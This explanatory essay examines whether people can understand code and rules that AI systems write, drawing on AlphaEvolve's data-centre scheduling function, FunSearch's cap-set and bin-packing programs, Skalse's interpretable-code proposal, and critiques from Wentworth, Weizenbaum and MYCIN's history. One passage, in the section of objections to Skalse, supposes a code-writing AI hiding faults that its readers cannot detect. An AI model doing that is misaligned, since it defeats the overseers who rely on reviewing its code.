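# Whether People Can Understand Explicit Code and Rules Written by AI

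## Explicit components and what it means to understand one

In an explicit component of a computer system, decisions are written out as code, rules or a symbolic model, such as a set of equations. In a learned component, such as a neural network, behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training. Engineers have long considered explicit components easier to inspect, but they formed that view when people wrote all of them. AI systems now write code too, and it is an open question whether people can still understand the result well enough to decide if it should run.

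### One job in two forms

Take a machine with two sensors that ought to agree, each reporting 0 or 1, and a warning light that should come on when they differ. In the programming language Python the component takes two lines:

```python
def warning(a, b):
    return 1 if a != b else 0
```

A small neural network does the same job with nine numbers:

| Unit | Reads | Weights | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
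| Hidden unit 1 | sensor a, sensor b | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Hidden unit 2 | sensor a, sensor b | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Output | hidden unit 1, hidden unit 2 | 1, −2 | 0 |

Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products and a constant. The two hidden units then replace any negative result with zero. The function being computed is called XOR. It requires the hidden units because no single straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0 (Ma 2025, *Goodfellow Deep Learning*).

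Anyone who knows a little Python can read the code and change it. For example, they could add one condition to make the light come on only when sensor a reports 1 and sensor b does not. A reader of the table has to calculate the output. When both sensors report 1, hidden unit 1 is 2, hidden unit 2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, so the light stays off. There are only four combinations of inputs, so a patient reader can check a network of this size completely by doing four such calculations.

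Now suppose someone fits new sensors that report fractions, and both report 0.5. The code compares two equal numbers and leaves the light off. In the network, hidden unit 1 comes to 1, hidden unit 2 to 0, and the light comes on although the sensors agree perfectly. The table contains no comparison at all. It adds the two readings and gives its highest output when they sum to 1, which amounted to the same thing as long as the readings were whole numbers. A reader can work that out from the weights but has to go looking for it, whereas `a != b` is in plain view. (The code has its own trouble with the new sensors: readings of 0.50 and 0.51 also light the lamp.)

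These weights are round numbers because the job is small enough for a person to pick them by hand. Training rarely produces such neat weights, and networks quickly become harder to read as they grow. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, presents a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, all trained on simple jobs such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, which a programmer can do in one line of code. The largest network that he and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they have not reached that understanding of one with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten numbers. Their standard is high, since they want to deduce from the weights, without running examples, how often the network will be right.

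Some information can be read from a network's weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a network trained on a small video game. Without tools, the model identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that the network's inputs carried labels such as "agent", and that a skilled person could plot the first layer in three lines of Python and recognise most of the games. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to do the same. Naming the game is much easier than predicting the network's next move.

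Some networks fit neither definition. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits. The code could use formulas and drawn strokes, but no fitting of any kind. The network was never trained, but it still runs as a table of numbers, and a reader would do better to start from the script that produced them.

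### Why people expected code to be legible

People used to be confident that they could understand explicit components, partly because of the notation and partly because a person had written them at human speed. That person had reasons for setting a threshold at 40 rather than 60, and a colleague who could not see the reasons could ask.

Researchers still state the belief in much the same terms as before. *Scheduling That Speaks*, a 2026 paper on programs for job shop scheduling, contrasts opaque neural networks with programs that people can read and edit. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads AI for science at Google DeepMind, gave a practical reason in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. If a neural network assigns workloads to computers and something breaks, he said, engineers do not know how to debug it, so they would rather have a piece of code. But the paper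 and Kohli are both discussing programs that a machine found, so the belief now rests only on the notation, without an author who had reasons for the code and could explain them.

The question has become more relevant because AI can write code and rules with much less human labour. Ambitious rule-based systems used to take teams of experts years to build. In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, Joar Skalse expects that "a fleet of LLM [large language model] software engineers" could do this work and produce systems that are easier to trust than a neural network. AI already saves some engineering time. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. The system cut the engineering time for one routine used in training Google's Gemini models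 from several months to days.

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in ordinary software work, such agents inspect repositories (the stored files of a project), execute programs and revise their solutions. Their work typically reaches people as a pull request, a proposed change to a program submitted for review, which Meta calls a diff. Code review is the examination of that change before the project accepts it. Georgi Gerganov, a software maintainer, said in a comment Willison reproduced in June 2026 that he would use his local coding model much more if reviewing pull requests did not take up so much of his time.

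A specification states what a program must do, but not how. "The light is on exactly when the sensors differ" is a specification, but it is incomplete for the fractional sensors because it doesn't state how large a difference counts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking the proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is the program that checks every step of the proof.

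### Four grades of legibility

A component is legible if an overseer can understand it well enough to judge it. The overseer is the person responsible for deciding whether the component may be used, and has realistic skill and limited time. Legibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. Kohli makes the same point about interpretability, which he says has no crisp definition and "is grounded in the human observer".

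"Well enough" covers at least four different achievements. The warning light is almost too easy a case for telling them apart, so it helps to set beside it a function that AlphaEvolve wrote and that Google runs across its data centres. Google's scheduler, Borg, scores every machine that could take a waiting job and sends the job to the highest scorer, subject to some other objectives. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and *m* the share of its free memory. The score is

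−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Google DeepMind (2025) says the function recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and lists interpretability first among the advantages of writing it as human-readable code.

Line-level readability means that a reader can say what each part does on its own. A reader can do this immediately for the comparison in the warning code, and after a moment's thought for hidden unit 2, which is above zero only when both sensors report 1. The scheduling function is also readable at this level, but some of its names are misleading. In the code, the names for *c* and *m* end in "residual", which suggests what would be left over, but they measure what the job would use. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the function favours tight fits, when it actually favours machines with plenty of room.

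Whole-system understanding means that a reader can predict what the whole system will do on untried inputs, as with the fractional sensors. A reader can do this for the scheduling function with some arithmetic. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they are not, so an uneven fit lowers the score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, one with 20 processors and 8 gigabytes scores −5.8, and one with 20 processors and 40 gigabytes scores −2.2 and is chosen. Best Fit, the simple packing rule that *AgenticEvolve* (2026) takes as its starting program for a similar task, puts each item where the least room remains, so it would have chosen the first machine. Predicting the function's choices is not enough to predict how the data centre will behave. For that, Google's engineers relied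 on a simulator, a test on workloads not used in the search, and measurements after the rollout.

Design rationale is the reasons why a component has the form it does. In the warning network, a reader can work out that the −2 is there to cancel what hidden unit 1 produces when both sensors report 1. For the scheduling function, Novikov and colleagues give test results but no reason for the four terms or their equal weight. The ratios are easy to rationalise, since Google wanted to avoid machines running out of memory while their processors sit idle. It is harder to guess why emptier machines should score higher. The search started from the function already in production, so that preference could be a discovery or could come from the engineers' version.

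A missing rationale can cause harm even when every line is clear. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk.

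Checkability means that a reader can find out, in the time available, whether a given claim about the component is true. Some claims about a component are easier to check than others. A reader can establish in a minute that the scheduling function never sends a job to a machine too small for it, because Borg only submits machines it has already found capable. It is less certain that the function never fails outright. A job that asked for no memory would make *m* zero, so *c*/*m* would be a division by zero, and whether such a job can ever arrive depends on code elsewhere. Reading the function cannot confirm the 0.7% at all. Checking also doesn't require the other kinds of understanding, since anyone can verify the warning network with four sums without knowing why it works.

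### Lipton's distinctions

Lipton had made similar distinctions for machine learning models. He described three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep networks. Lipton's other category is post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a model after the fact through words, pictures or similar cases. Such explanations can be useful without revealing how the model works.

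Decomposability is close to line-level readability, and Lipton's warning that a part's obvious meaning can mislead applies to both. In a linear model, for example, the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age or infancy. Simulatability resembles whole-system understanding but is less demanding in one respect, because a person can follow a single path down an enormous decision tree in a minute and know nothing about the other paths. Lipton allows for this by suggesting two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the length of a run.

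Algorithmic transparency is awkward to apply to machine-written code, because the procedure that produced the code is itself largely a learned component. A design rationale supplied on request is a post-hoc explanation. Lipton thinks people are interpretable only in this sense, since for all anyone knows we decide by one process and explain by another. Being able to ask the programmer was therefore never quite the guarantee that people assumed. A language model can also answer such questions fluently, and Lipton's caution that explanations can be plausible and misleading applies to the programmer's and the model's alike. Lipton's classification doesn't include checkability. He comes nearest to it when discussing a legal right to explanation, where he says that a useful explanation must rest on falsifiable propositions and leave room to contest them.

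Lipton also doubted that any type of model is inherently legible, writing that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". An unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The warning network's nine numbers are easier to master than an alarm system of nine thousand rules. Lipton argued from the limits of human cognition and did not measure the point at which readers give up, but his argument is reason enough not to presume that a component is legible because it consists of rules.

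### Three views and six questions

There are three views about reading machine-written code. The first is that explicit code is legible whoever writes it, because any reader can see the names and the logic. The second, close to Lipton's doubt, is that being explicit never made large systems legible, so having AI write them changes less than people suppose. The third is that people no longer need to read the code. *Does code quality still matter* (2026) raises that possibility without endorsing it. It says that quality matters while people have to review code and fix its bugs, and that nobody yet knows what happens once they no longer do.

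Six questions divide these views:

1. Can people read as much code as machines write? A legible page is of little use to an overseer who never reaches it.
2. Do people understand the machine-written code that they do read, or only feel that they do?
3. Can they understand optimisations that exceed human skill, where no expert would have written the code that way?
4. Can developers get legible code by asking for it, and how much performance do they give up in return?
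5. How far can tests and proofs take the place of reading, given that somebody still has to decide what to test and what to prove?
6. Can an overseer rely on the system that wrote the code, and on what evidence, if nobody reads what it wrote?

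## The case that explicit code stays legible whoever writes it

Joar Skalse argued for this view in 2023, in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*. The argument starts from the fact that people can trust some solutions without trusting whoever produced them. A mathematical proof is valid if every step checks out, even if the mathematician who wrote it is careless or dishonest. But nobody can confirm that a chess move is good just by looking at it, so people have to trust the player's skill and intentions or be good at chess themselves. Skalse compares this difference to the one in computer science between NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and larger classes where quick checks probably don't exist.

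Much of what people want from AI resembles the chess move, and automation loses its point if somebody has to check every output. Skalse lists three ways of trusting what a neural network produces:

1. Check the output itself, and use the network only where that is possible.
2. Trust the network because people have examined it, for example by studying its internals or attacking it with hostile inputs.
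3. Trust the network because of the way its developers trained it.

He then proposes a fourth option, in which the network writes an interpretable program and the program produces the outputs. An overseer who trusts the program doesn't have to trust the network or judge each chess move. This is the first option applied to the program instead of each move, since the program is itself an output, but the overseer checks it once and can then use it a million times.

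### The medical adviser

Skalse's example is a language model that gives medical advice and should never recommend homeopathy. Developers can make such a recommendation unlikely by training the model against it and then trying to trick the model into giving it, but they can't test every input or follow what the weights are doing. Instead, they can have the model write an expert system, a program that uses explicit rules to reach its advice.

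Suppose the expert system has 3,000 rules, each ending in one entry from a fixed list of 400 recommendations. A doctor can check that it never recommends homeopathy by reading only the 400 entries, because the system can't recommend anything else, whatever a patient answers. A language model has no such list because it generates a new answer each time.

Skalse also wants the advice to be truthful and unbiased, and the list doesn't help the doctor check that. She has to go through the rules and use her medical knowledge to judge whether each one sends the right patients to the right entry. She has a fair chance of catching a mistake in one line, such as a rule that treats asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk. If the same effect came from six rules acting together, she could easily miss it.

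The comparison with proofs is weaker here because a program comes without a theorem. A proof has to establish a stated theorem, and whether it does is a matter of logic. With a program, the overseer has to supply the claims to check. The expert system could therefore pass the test for homeopathy and still fail a test that nobody thought of.

### If no legible program exists

Skalse doesn't know whether a legible program could do the job of a chief executive. But he argues that if none could, nobody will be able to interpret a neural network that does the job either. If researchers fully understood such a network, they could describe what it does in terms that people can follow, and turning that description into code would produce a legible program for the job.

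This follows only for a complete interpretation, which Skalse calls strong interpretability. Researchers may discover that one part of a network responds to faces without being able to write a program that recognises faces. Their explanation then relies on the weights for everything it leaves out. Such partial knowledge could be very useful to an overseer, and it could be available even if no legible program exists. An interpretation that explains most of what a network does yields a program that reproduces only that part, and in top-level chess the rest may decide the game.

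A network can be hard to explain even when its task is easy to code. Hilton and his colleagues have not yet managed to explain a 432-weight network whose task takes one line of code. A commenter on Skalse's post argued more generally that if someone can explain a network, the network and its explanation together are already an explained program for the task. Producing *some* explained program is therefore never harder than explaining a given network, and being free to start from scratch should often make it easier.

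None of this shows that anyone can find the program. Skalse concedes that a language model may be unable to write code for a task it can do itself, just as people can't write programs for everything they can do. He regards this as an empirical question. In the comments he adds that a legible program might exist but be too hard to find in practice, even with the help of powerful AI systems.

### Objections from the comments

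One commenter doubted that intelligence has a legible form at all, because every known example comes from a brain or a trained network, and the workings of both may be too detailed and messy to understand except in outline. Skalse thought this was probably true to some extent, and replied that strong interpretability would then fail as well. The reply is fair as a comparison of two lines of research, but an overseer would still have nothing they could understand. The better answer is that many jobs are far narrower than general intelligence.

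Another asked for a hard task on which an expert system would be more robust than a small network trained on GPT-4's answers, since large sets of rules tend to fail on unusual cases. Skalse had no example. He thought expert systems had been held back more by the labour of building them than by their performance (IBM's Watson took a large team four years), and he would accept somewhat worse results in exchange for transparency. Google's scheduling function is now a partial answer, since it outperformed a learned alternative at one narrow job.

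A third question was how anyone would know that the network writing the code was safe. Skalse said that in theory they don't need to know, if they can verify the code independently. In practice, he accepted that the network must write code without hiding faults that its readers can't detect. This weakens the proof analogy, because a proof can be checked whatever the mathematician's intentions. He expected this limited cooperation to be fairly easy to get, since writing software is a short-term task that doesn't require lasting goals. That was more plausible in 2023, when a model typically wrote a function on request, than it is for coding agents that work through a whole repository over many steps.

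One commenter objected that a strong chess program has to reward features of a position that look arbitrary, simply because positions with those features have tended to win. The only explanation for such a rule is that it works on average. Skalse accepted this, provided that people can understand the feature itself. People often give each other similar advice, for instance that it often helps to solve a maze backwards from the end. He thus requires line-level readability but not design rationale. He would even accept a large collection of simple rules of thumb if each one were intelligible, although it may be impossible to predict what a thousand such rules will do together.

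The same commenter suggested a compromise. Language models could write a thousand small Python functions, each detecting one feature of a position, such as whether White still has both bishops or has three pawns in front of the king. A neural network would then weigh the results. This network could be smaller than one that takes only the raw board as input, so researchers would have less to interpret. An ordinary search through possible moves, written as code, could use the network's evaluations. Skalse agreed that competitive programs would probably need some learned components in practice, and thought that partial success would still be useful.

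### What people can do with anybody's code

Some advantages of code don't depend on how well the author writes. A person can search a program for every line that sends an email, run one function on its own, or compare two versions and see which lines differ. They can also change one threshold and leave everything else alone. Further training of a neural network, by contrast, can shift almost every weight slightly, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of those shifts.

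*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 10,672 different machine-written programs from 121 runs of systems that work like AlphaEvolve. The researchers compared each version with its parent and found that about 30% of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. They also moved the numerical constants of some programs into a block at the top and retuned them, to see how much of an improvement came from better numbers rather than new ideas.

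The record of changes can partly make up for a missing author. Each run in the study made a hundred attempts, but on the mathematical tasks the best program was typically six edits away from the starting one, so a reader who wants to know how it came about has about six comparisons to make. However, software did most of the analysis, including a language model that sorted the edits into nine types. The study therefore shows that explicit code is easy to dissect, but it doesn't establish that a person can understand it.

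People can also check an explanation of explicit code against the code itself. *Scheduling That Speaks* describes a machine-found program that decides which job a factory should process next. One of its rules adds up five weighted quantities and, if the total is above zero, favours the job with the most work remaining. The weights include +1.20 for the number of available operations and −1.84 for the variability of their durations. The paper uses a language model to explain such rules in ordinary words, and suggests a test that an overseer could apply by hand: the explanation may mention only things that appear in the program, and it must get the plus and minus signs right.

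### FunSearch and the cap sets

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, provides the best example of people learning something from machine-written code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of *n*-digit strings, made from the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians knew the size of the largest cap set only for strings of up to six digits.

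The researchers wrote most of the program, which went through the strings in order of priority and added each one that didn't break the rule. FunSearch wrote only the function that set the priorities, so the result was a valid cap set however strange the function was. For strings of eight digits, the largest known cap set had 496 members, and four of FunSearch's 140 runs found one with 512. The successful function checked whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from the two ends of a string. This pattern helped the team simplify the program by hand into an explicit description of the set.

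Reading the code was more clearly useful on a related problem. As *n* increases, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like *C*ⁿ for some unknown number *C*, which mathematicians had shown to be at least 2.2180. FunSearch wrote a program that builds an "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, and this raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the twelve positions of a string as four groups of three, and they confirmed that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged.

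Next they restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. That left far fewer possibilities, so the search could handle strings of up to 24 digits, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The first search had raised the bound by 0.0004, and this one, which used what people had read in the code, raised it by another 0.0018.

In *FunSearch*, a talk about the system he helped build, Fawzi (2026) uses the phrase "actionable interpretability" for such programs. The readers found one structure in the function, tested it and used it, without needing a reason for every number. Fawzi also says that searching for short programs mattered, and FunSearch did favour shorter programs when choosing which to build on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues originally claimed only that the programs are easier to read than a list of numbers, and the list for their largest admissible set would have had 237,984 strings.

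### Two packing rules

FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. On one test with 5,000 items, its rule used 0.68% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while Best Fit used 3.98% more. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined whether experts could understand such rules and reached different conclusions about the two main rules.

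The first rule is for items of sizes 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. It uses a series of conditions to score each bin by the gap the item would leave. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the open bins have 55 and 100 units of room. Best Fit chooses the fuller bin, leaving a gap of 15. FunSearch's rule scores that bin 0.97 and the other 0.99, so it puts the item in the emptier one. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 would never be filled. Herrmann and Pallez read the code and found that the rule accepts very tight fits, otherwise leaves a gap of more than 21, and contains ten lines that never matter.

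The second rule, for a different mix of sizes, is only a few lines long. For an item of size *s* and a bin with capacity *c* and remaining room *b*, it first calculates

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

The rule reverses the sign of the score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly, then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the arithmetic, but the last step kept them from understanding the rule from its code. They had to run it on 50,000 items and compare its choices with those of Worst Fit, which picks the emptiest bin. When no bin fits exactly, the rule roughly opens a new bin unless an open one would have a gap of more than about 20 left, a number that does not appear in the code. They say they would have had to do the same work for a black box.

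A few lines of explicit code can therefore be illegible to specialists, so the first view can't rest on the code's form alone. But the same study also gives that view some support. Herrmann and Pallez found the principle behind both rules, then wrote a family of simpler ones with two thresholds, one for how tight a fit must be and one for the smallest gap otherwise worth leaving. With well-chosen thresholds, these beat the first FunSearch rule by 0.71% on average and the second by 0.12%. The researchers grant that this is close to the collaboration FunSearch's creators had in mind, and that knowing in advance that something better than Best Fit existed may have helped them.

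### Google's choice of a readable rule

According to *AlphaEvolve*, Google chose its seven-line scheduling function over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The function performed better, and engineers could interpret, debug, predict and deploy it more easily. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the function had been in production for over a year.

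This is good evidence that a large company values legible code in a critical system. It is weaker evidence of how much the company would give up for it, because the readable option also performed better, by an amount the paper doesn't report.

Ease of deployment is also not unique to code. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a learned model compiled directly into Borg, the same scheduler. The model goes through the same testing and rollout as any other code change and typically returns a result in 9 microseconds. With enough engineering, a learned component can share some of the practical advantages of code, but this doesn't make it readable.

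In both the scheduling and cap set examples, the machine wrote a small scoring function, and a larger program around it guaranteed that the result would be valid. A reader who misunderstood the function could misjudge how good the results would be, but they would still be valid.

### Later systems

Researchers and companies have since used the approach much more widely. Fawzi credits AlphaEvolve with helping to advance hundreds of mathematical problems. Google Cloud, which sells the system, reports that it improved warehouse routes at FM Logistic by 10.4% over an already optimised baseline, and describes the resulting algorithm as clear and human-readable.

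Controllers for machines can also be written as explicit programs. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) traces this idea back to work from 2018, including decision trees that allow formal verification. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses language models to write the controllers, and reports that they are competitive with trained networks and much easier to interpret. It is less clear how much easier they are for an overseer to understand. *Scheduling That Speaks*, which makes a similar claim for its factory programs, leaves studies with human readers to future work.

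*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of 67 problems, is the most informative successor because it used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In one, called "generalizer mode", the system had to write a single program that would work for a problem of any size. For one problem, about sets of points that contain certain lines, it built a construction out of complicated surfaces. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces by hand with simpler ones, added some ideas from probability, and found a better construction than any previously known.

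In "search mode", AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for the best solution to one case within a time limit. This was the team's standard choice when it only wanted a good result. Georgiev and colleagues say that people can't easily interpret those programs, although they can still study the solutions. Whether AlphaEvolve wrote instructive or obscure code therefore depended on the job. When the team wanted interpretable programs that worked for every size, it got them by giving AlphaEvolve less information, showing it the best earlier solutions only for small cases.

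## The case that explicit form does not make a large system legible

Google's scheduling function and FunSearch's priority functions are short, and sceptics think this is why people could learn from them. They argue that large systems of code and rules were hard to understand long before AI wrote any, so we shouldn't expect such systems to become legible just because AI writes them.

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described gigantic programs that teams had built up over many years, such as the target selection systems that the US military used in Vietnam. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and no person or small team could understand its inner workings. He argued that people therefore acted on rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could change the rules much, because any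 substantial modification would probably break the system. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* has a chapter on incomprehensible programs.

Weizenbaum didn't think every big program was like this. He made exceptions for Dendral, which contained a great deal of chemistry, and Mathlab, which contained a great deal of applied mathematics. A user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer must either have found a programming error or disagree with a particular mathematical theory, which they can look up. The military systems had no such theory behind them. Their programmers had combined various techniques until the systems worked.

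His student Ronni Rosenberg added in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that incomprehensibility depends on who is trying to understand the system, and is not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. An overseer is closer to the analyst, because knowing how to use a system is no basis for approving its code.

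This history shows that explicit systems can be illegible, but not that they have to be. There are four arguments about why some become illegible, and AI authorship affects each differently.

### Names that do the reader's work

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that readers credit explicit models for understanding that comes from the labels. His example is a causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. The season affects the chances that it rains and that the sprinkler is on. Rain or the sprinkler can wet the sidewalk, which makes it slippery.

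The mathematics makes no use of these names. Wentworth points out that the same model could describe his sleep, or have random strings for labels:

| Sprinkler model | Sleep model | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| season | season | kf3 |
| sprinkler | room temperature | wq8 |
| rain | exercise | zt1 |
| wet sidewalk | sleep quality | bn6 |
| slippery sidewalk | productivity the next day | hr4 |

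Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain and, independently, a 40% chance that the sprinkler is on, and that the sidewalk is wet if either happens and dry otherwise. The chance of a wet sidewalk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should raise the probability of rain from 30% to 0.3/0.58, or about 52%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 30%.

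A reader of the third column can do the same calculations. Observing bn6 raises the probability of zt1 to 52%, and also observing wq8 lowers it again. The reader can still predict the model's conclusions but can't judge whether they are any good, because nobody knows what to look for in the world to check zt1.

Wentworth expects the objection that a causal model was never meant to connect its labels to the world. He agrees, but says that interpretability is about making that connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds to trees, they count it as a success because they learned what the neuron stands for. If a programmer labels a node "tree", somebody still has to check that the node reliably tracks trees, and Wentworth thinks this is no easier than checking the neuron. The label can even do harm by persuading readers that they already know what the node stands for.

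The names ending in "residual" in Google's scheduling function had this effect. But the argument is weaker for programs than for diagrams. A reader could discover that those names were wrong because the code shows how to calculate each quantity. If a program sets `rain` to true when a gauge reads more than 2 millimetres, a reader can trace the name back to an instrument. Operations also keep their meaning when the names change. If the warning-light code used random names for its two sensors, a reader could still see that it compares two things.

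One commenter agreed with Wentworth's point but thought his title went too far. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters for a job and an explicit model needs five, the explicit model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion respectively, the explicit model may still be easier to interpret in some technical sense, but in practice nobody can interpret either. The commenter suggested the title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" instead.

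That narrower claim is hard to dispute. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an explicit causal model has one advantage even if it is a giant mess. The people who build it know from the start that it works by applying the rules of probability to a huge diagram of causes. If researchers discovered that a neural network worked this way, they would consider it a great advance, even if they couldn't say what most of the diagram meant.

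A third participant remarked that nobody would have time to write labels for a billion nodes. A language model can write that many, so machine-written systems can have sensible-looking names throughout. But the overseer would have to check that each name is accurate, and a plausible but wrong name is more dangerous than a meaningless one such as zt1.

### Rules that affect each other

A reader may understand each rule in a system and still not understand the system. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, compared a large program to a society of small courts, each of which can call on the others for help. The programmer writes the principles that each court follows, but has only a sketchy idea of when the others will call on it. As people add patches that they only partly understand, the programmer "begins to hope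 instead of know". Minsky expected this to get worse once several people could work on one program from different consoles, because the program could improve while none of them understood all of it. (He meant this partly as good news, since he was arguing that programs could do more than their authors had precisely worked out.)

The number of pairs of rules to check grows much faster than the number of rules. A system of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 rules and 49,995,000 for 10,000 rules. At a minute per pair, an overseer could check the smaller system in just over three hours, but the larger one would take about 450 years of full-time work. Reading each of the 10,000 rules once, at a minute per rule, would take only 21 eight-hour days. Rules can also interact in larger groups, and 10,000 rules form about 167 billion groups of three.

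These are worst-case numbers. Most rules in a real system have no effect on most others, and an overseer who knows which pairs can't interact can ignore them. Modular design lets the overseer identify such pairs in advance. Suppose the 10,000 rules are in 100 modules of 100 rules each, and rules in different modules can influence each other only through what the modules pass between them. Each module has 4,950 pairs of rules, which makes 495,000 across all the modules, and there are 4,950 pairs of modules. The total is 499,950, a hundredth of the original number.

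Modules reduce the overseer's work just as much when somebody changes a single rule. Without modules, the changed rule could affect any of the 9,999 others. With them, the overseer has to consider the 99 other rules in the same module. The overseer then has to consider the module's interactions with the 99 other modules only if the module's output has changed.

Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of interactions a reader must consider only if two conditions hold. First, modules must affect each other only through declared connections, so there can be no shared data that any rule can change. Second, the description of each connection must cover everything that other modules rely on, such as the order in which results arrive. Explicit code has an advantage over a neural network on the first condition, because an automatic check can reject code that bypasses a declared connection.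 It is harder to check that the descriptions are complete.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, looked modular but was not. Its rules took the form "if these things are true, there is evidence for that". Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, studied the rules while trying to build a program to teach them to medical students, and found that many did not stand on their own.

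One MYCIN rule concerned whether an organism can grow in the presence of oxygen. Its first condition was that the answer "is not known", and MYCIN tried the rule only after all the ordinary rules on the subject. A reader therefore can't tell when the rule applies without knowing all the others. Another rule inferred likely bacteria from the patient's alcoholism, but first checked that the patient was over 17, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguished the age condition from the medical evidence, and swapping the two conditions would have changed which questions MYCIN asked.

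Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that the project's team had started with the usual view of rules as "modular and independently changeable", but came to think that people had to design and maintain the rules as a whole.

Good modules can also decay. In a paper on the ageing of software, the engineer David Parnas describes how a program becomes harder to understand when people who don't know its original design keep changing it. Anyone who wants to understand the program must then know both the design and all the exceptions to it. Eventually neither the original designers nor the people who changed it understand it. Coding agents can make such changes much faster than people can, but they can also reorganise a messy program that no human team would have had time to repair. The interaction argument therefore applies fully to an unstructured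 collection of rules, but much less to a system whose module boundaries someone enforces.

### Reasons that never reach the page

MYCIN could answer "why?", but its answers were disappointing. Clancey reproduces a consultation in which it asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. When the user asks why, MYCIN replies that this will help it decide whether the patient is immunosuppressed. When the user asks why twice more, it replies that this will help it decide whether the patient has received steroids, and then which organisms are causing the infection. MYCIN could only restate its rules, which didn't include the fact that steroids weaken the immune response and so allow bacteria normally present in the body to cause disease.

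One clear example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can deliberately break the rule when a child has an infection that might be fatal, because death is a worse harm than stained teeth. A reader who has only the rule can't tell whether it prevents stained teeth or something fatal, so they can't judge when to break it.

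Clancey found that physicians often can't explain the rules they follow, or can do so only slowly and tentatively, so the missing reasons don't imply careless authors. An experienced doctor doesn't need to think about the steps between the drug and its effect on teeth, because they are the same for every patient. It still helped to have human authors to ask. When the team reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system called NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to unravel them.

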